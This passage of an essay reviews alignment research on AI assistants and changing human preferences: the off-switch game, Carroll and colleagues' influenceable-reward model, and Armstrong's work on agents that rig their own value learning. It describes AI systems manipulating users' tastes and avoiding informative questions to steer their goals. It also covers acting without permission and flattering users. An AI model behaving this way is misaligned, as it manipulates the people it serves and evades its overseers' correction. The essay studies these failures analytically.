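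The assistant's prior is also a problem. The off-switch game was supposed to make a machine safe even if nobody could write down the right values for it. But once answers can mislead, a machine with a strange prior may be sure enough of a bad plan to go ahead without permission. Neth adds that a machine designed to be averse to risk, as in Buchak's theory, may even avoid free information because it could be misleading. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a human of limited rationality, a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone, but Neth's examples show that uncertainty isn't enough.

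He mentions one more complication and sets it aside: the assistant's proposal might change what Alice wants.

### When the trial changes the taste

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for that complication. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action in some state of the world, receives a reward and moves to another state. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

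T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are the states that follow. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same meal may score −2 by one and 3 by another. The model doesn't specify which score counts. If no policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

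In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He currently values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the theories breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him.

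Learning to like chilli has the same structure, with five meals at a reward of −2 followed by meals at 3. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story in such an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence look desirable. This seems to be the paper's most important point about acquired tastes. Most people would welcome help learning to like chilli but would be appalled by what happened to Bob, and the reward numbers don't explain the difference.

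The paper compares eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change. The table applies them to ten chilli meals for a beginner, using the earlier invented scores. It assumes that she will certainly acquire the taste if an assistant serves her the meals, that she would never have started eating chilli on her own, and that a meal without chilli scores 0 by both her old taste and her new one.

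| Notion | Standard for scoring each meal | Ten chilli meals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste at that meal | 5, so serve them | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The taste she ends with | 30, so serve them | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The taste she starts with | −20, so don't | Locks in present tastes and may leave her later self miserable |
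| Natural shifts reward | The tastes she would have had without the assistant | −20, so don't | Gives up on improving her tastes beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste at that meal, with no influence on how her tastes develop | Forbidden | May leave the assistant with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her present taste, one meal ahead | −2 at the first meal, so don't | Makes the assistant less capable and still permits influence that pays at once |
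| Privileged reward | One taste that somebody has declared correct | 30 or −20 | Requires somebody to choose the correct taste |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have | Forbidden, because the beginner would prefer no chilli | May permit only inaction |

A policy qualifies under ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing on every reward function the person could reach. The assistant must then choose a qualifying policy that can't be improved on one of these reward functions without scoring lower on another.

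An assistant that judges by a person's initial taste can still have a reason to influence her. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry won't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would encourage him to write, and once he was a poet he would dislike it, at −10 a step. The assistant would keep encouraging him because it would still be using the standards he held before he became a poet.

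How far ahead an assistant plans also matters. Under real-time reward, eight chilli meals give a total of −1 and nine give 2, so a system will start serving the beginner chilli if it plans nine meals ahead but not if it plans eight. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that the person can't reverse. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the person could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

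Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable remedy. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

The paper argues that developers already use some of these notions without saying so. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward, which may help explain why such models flatter their users. The correspondences are loose, and the paper's own examples are toy problems in which the system fully knows the reward functions. Real assistants would also have to learn those functions.

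*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that doing nothing automatically satisfies ParetoUD's first condition, so the criterion would often recommend inaction. It concludes that an assistant can't decide how to act from caution alone and needs some view about which changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues largely concede this. They suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build it at all. That advice is reasonable for a machine that could convert Bob, but hardly for a cookery assistant.

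The mathematics is more manageable if the assistant can't influence the human's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) rules out such influence by letting the preferences change in every round but fixing the whole sequence before the game begins. This covers a woman who wants ice cream in July and soup in January, but not one whose taste for opera depends on whether her assistant ever plays her any.

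### Steering what the assistant learns

A system can also raise its expected score by choosing what evidence it gets, without changing the person. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an example taken from an Eddie Izzard joke. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it already knows they will say "cake". It will choose not to ask, because asking and then baking one cake would score 1, while staying evenly divided and causing three deaths has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

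An assistant that found film tickets easier to get than opera tickets might likewise avoid asking about opera, or might ask about it on an evening when its principal was tired.

Armstrong's remedy begins with a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For each candidate utility function u and each action a,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

The agent may expect to learn something, but it can't expect to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If it knows that the answer will be "cake", it must value cakes already. Armstrong then finds a loophole in this condition. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cake or death is easier to produce, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. Cake and death are still equally likely to be the answer, so the condition holds, but hearing the answer would lower the agent's score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids asking.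 Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy".

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalises the problem. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker or 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career, because 9 is still more than 1.

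A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. The process meets a stricter condition, being uninfluenceable, if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent is finding out. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the point if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour that earns it a point, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the agent can change which colour earns the point after a given toss. The agent will make the arrangement, since losing at chess is much easier than winning.

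Armstrong and colleagues propose asking a counterfactual question. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope in an hour could write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal the person *would have written* had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In a small simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither parent and went for the banker's money, scoring −0.1 by the correct standard. The counterfactual agent scored 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues accept that their solution requires people to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

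The conditions work well for durian. If the assistant puts the visitor's chance of liking it at 0.5 and buys her a bite, the probability is equally likely to go to 0 or 1. Its expected value stays at 0.5, so the bite is an unbiased test. Five chilli meals would break the condition, because the probability that the beginner likes chilli might be close to 0 today and the assistant might expect it to be 0.7 after the meals. By Armstrong's standard, the assistant would be steering the beginner, even if she had asked for help.

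One could instead ask whether she is disposed to come to like chilli, a disposition the meals would only reveal. But Bob is disposed to come to like conspiracy theories, so his case would pass this test too. The counterfactual question, by contrast, is too strict. If a woman would never have gone to the opera without her assistant, what she would have wanted without it gives the assistant no reason to take her. The question guards against manipulation, but it also excludes most of the help she might want in acquiring a taste.

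### Present tastes, later tastes and considered ones

In ordinary cases there is a good argument for serving a person's current tastes. *static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI system should follow what someone wants now rather than what she wanted when developers trained it. If the visitor no longer likes vanilla, the assistant shouldn't keep bringing it to her on the basis of last year's data.

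But a person sometimes wants protection from her own future requests. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Her first request was pointless if the assistant always serves her present wish, but she can never change her mind if it holds her to that request.

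The argument for trusting a person's later tastes is that she has had the experience by then, so she is a better judge of something like durian. But her later satisfaction is much weaker evidence if the assistant worked to produce it. For example, Alice's assistant might find that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

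Weighting the selves, as Pettigrew does, doesn't remove this problem. However little weight a later self gets, an assistant could outweigh every present objection by making that self enthusiastic enough. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* runs into a similar problem when it applies the idea to an AI system's own goals. The system maximises across all the utility functions it might come to have, which makes it willing to accept correction but also gives it a reason to manipulate people into changing its goals. The draft therefore proposes penalties for utility functions with higher values and for actions that take more effort.

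Perhaps the assistant should serve the tastes that a person would endorse on reflection. This rule rightly lets it keep making black coffee for the man who is teaching himself to like it, because he endorses the change. It also protects Bob, but only if he reflects before his preferences change. Once converted, he would want the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later stopped believing them. Choosing when a person must reflect therefore means choosing between his earlier and later selves. The model by Carroll and colleagues can't directly represent a preference about changing preferences, though they suggest adding this.

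Considered preferences can also change. The post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants oranges if and only if he has been eating apples all week. Today he may wrongly believe that he will want apples again tomorrow. The post concludes that in practice it is better to assess preferences over time than at one moment. In theory, a wish such as "I want to be able to follow my different tastes at different times" could cover all of them at once. A commenter suspects that people are most inconsistent in wishes of this kind. A general wish for variety would also allow an assistant to suggest new foods, but it wouldn't specify which ones.

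For everyday tastes, it seems best to let a person's present self authorise the change, as long as she knows what the assistant is doing and can stop it. A woman who asks for help learning to like opera has accepted some dull evenings, so an assistant that gave up the first time she was bored would be letting her down. If she hasn't asked, the assistant can reasonably offer to help, but not keep trying to persuade her. This is a judgement about consent that doesn't follow from any of these models. It helps least with changes she can't undo, such as parenthood or addiction, because the right to stop is worth little there. In those cases the assistant has more reason to supply information and leave the taste alone.

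### What studies of users show

An assistant that relies on a person's considered view needs to distinguish a change of mind from a slip. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

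Some participants came to use fewer factors in their decisions, while others seemed to vary at random. Models that Keswani and colleagues trained on the answers made 5 to 16 per cent more errors for the most unstable participants than for the stable ones. The researchers think an assistant should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices often can't show which caused the change. The study lasted at most two weeks and concerned moral judgements, and participants didn't experience the outcomes in between. It shows that answers drift even when nobody has tried anything new, so an assistant shouldn't treat every change in the visitor's orders as a new taste.

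It is harder to find out whether recommender systems change what people like. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that platform policies, short observation periods and limited scale restrict studies of real users. Simulations can cover longer periods, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions.

*SimUSER* (2025) illustrates the second difficulty. A recommender showed only action and horror films to 50 simulated users run by language models, which rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Their ratings of action and horror tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, and their ratings of very different genres tended to fall. Repeated exposure has a similar effect on people, but language models learn from human writing and could reproduce the pattern without anything in them that corresponds to acquiring a taste.

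An assistant's effect on a population may matter as well as its effect on an individual. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work of Carroll and colleagues to groups whose values shift, and cites an argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should mean regulating how AI systems influence the development of human preferences. If the same assistant has been recommending durian to everyone in Singapore, it is partly responsible for their liking it, so their liking is weaker evidence for the visitor's prior about how she would have responded without the assistant's influence.

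*Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day study in which real users could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a more varied ranking. They clicked on 65.37 per cent of the personalised recommendations and 62.07 per cent of the varied ones, and the paper concludes that variety works best as an option users control. The difference in clicks is weak evidence about what would be good for them, since a beginner will seldom click on an opera she can't yet enjoy. But participants changed their settings 248 times, so at least some wanted a say in what they saw. A listener who hoped to acquire a taste for opera could use a control like this to ask for an aria every evening for a month, then turn it off if she still didn't enjoy opera.
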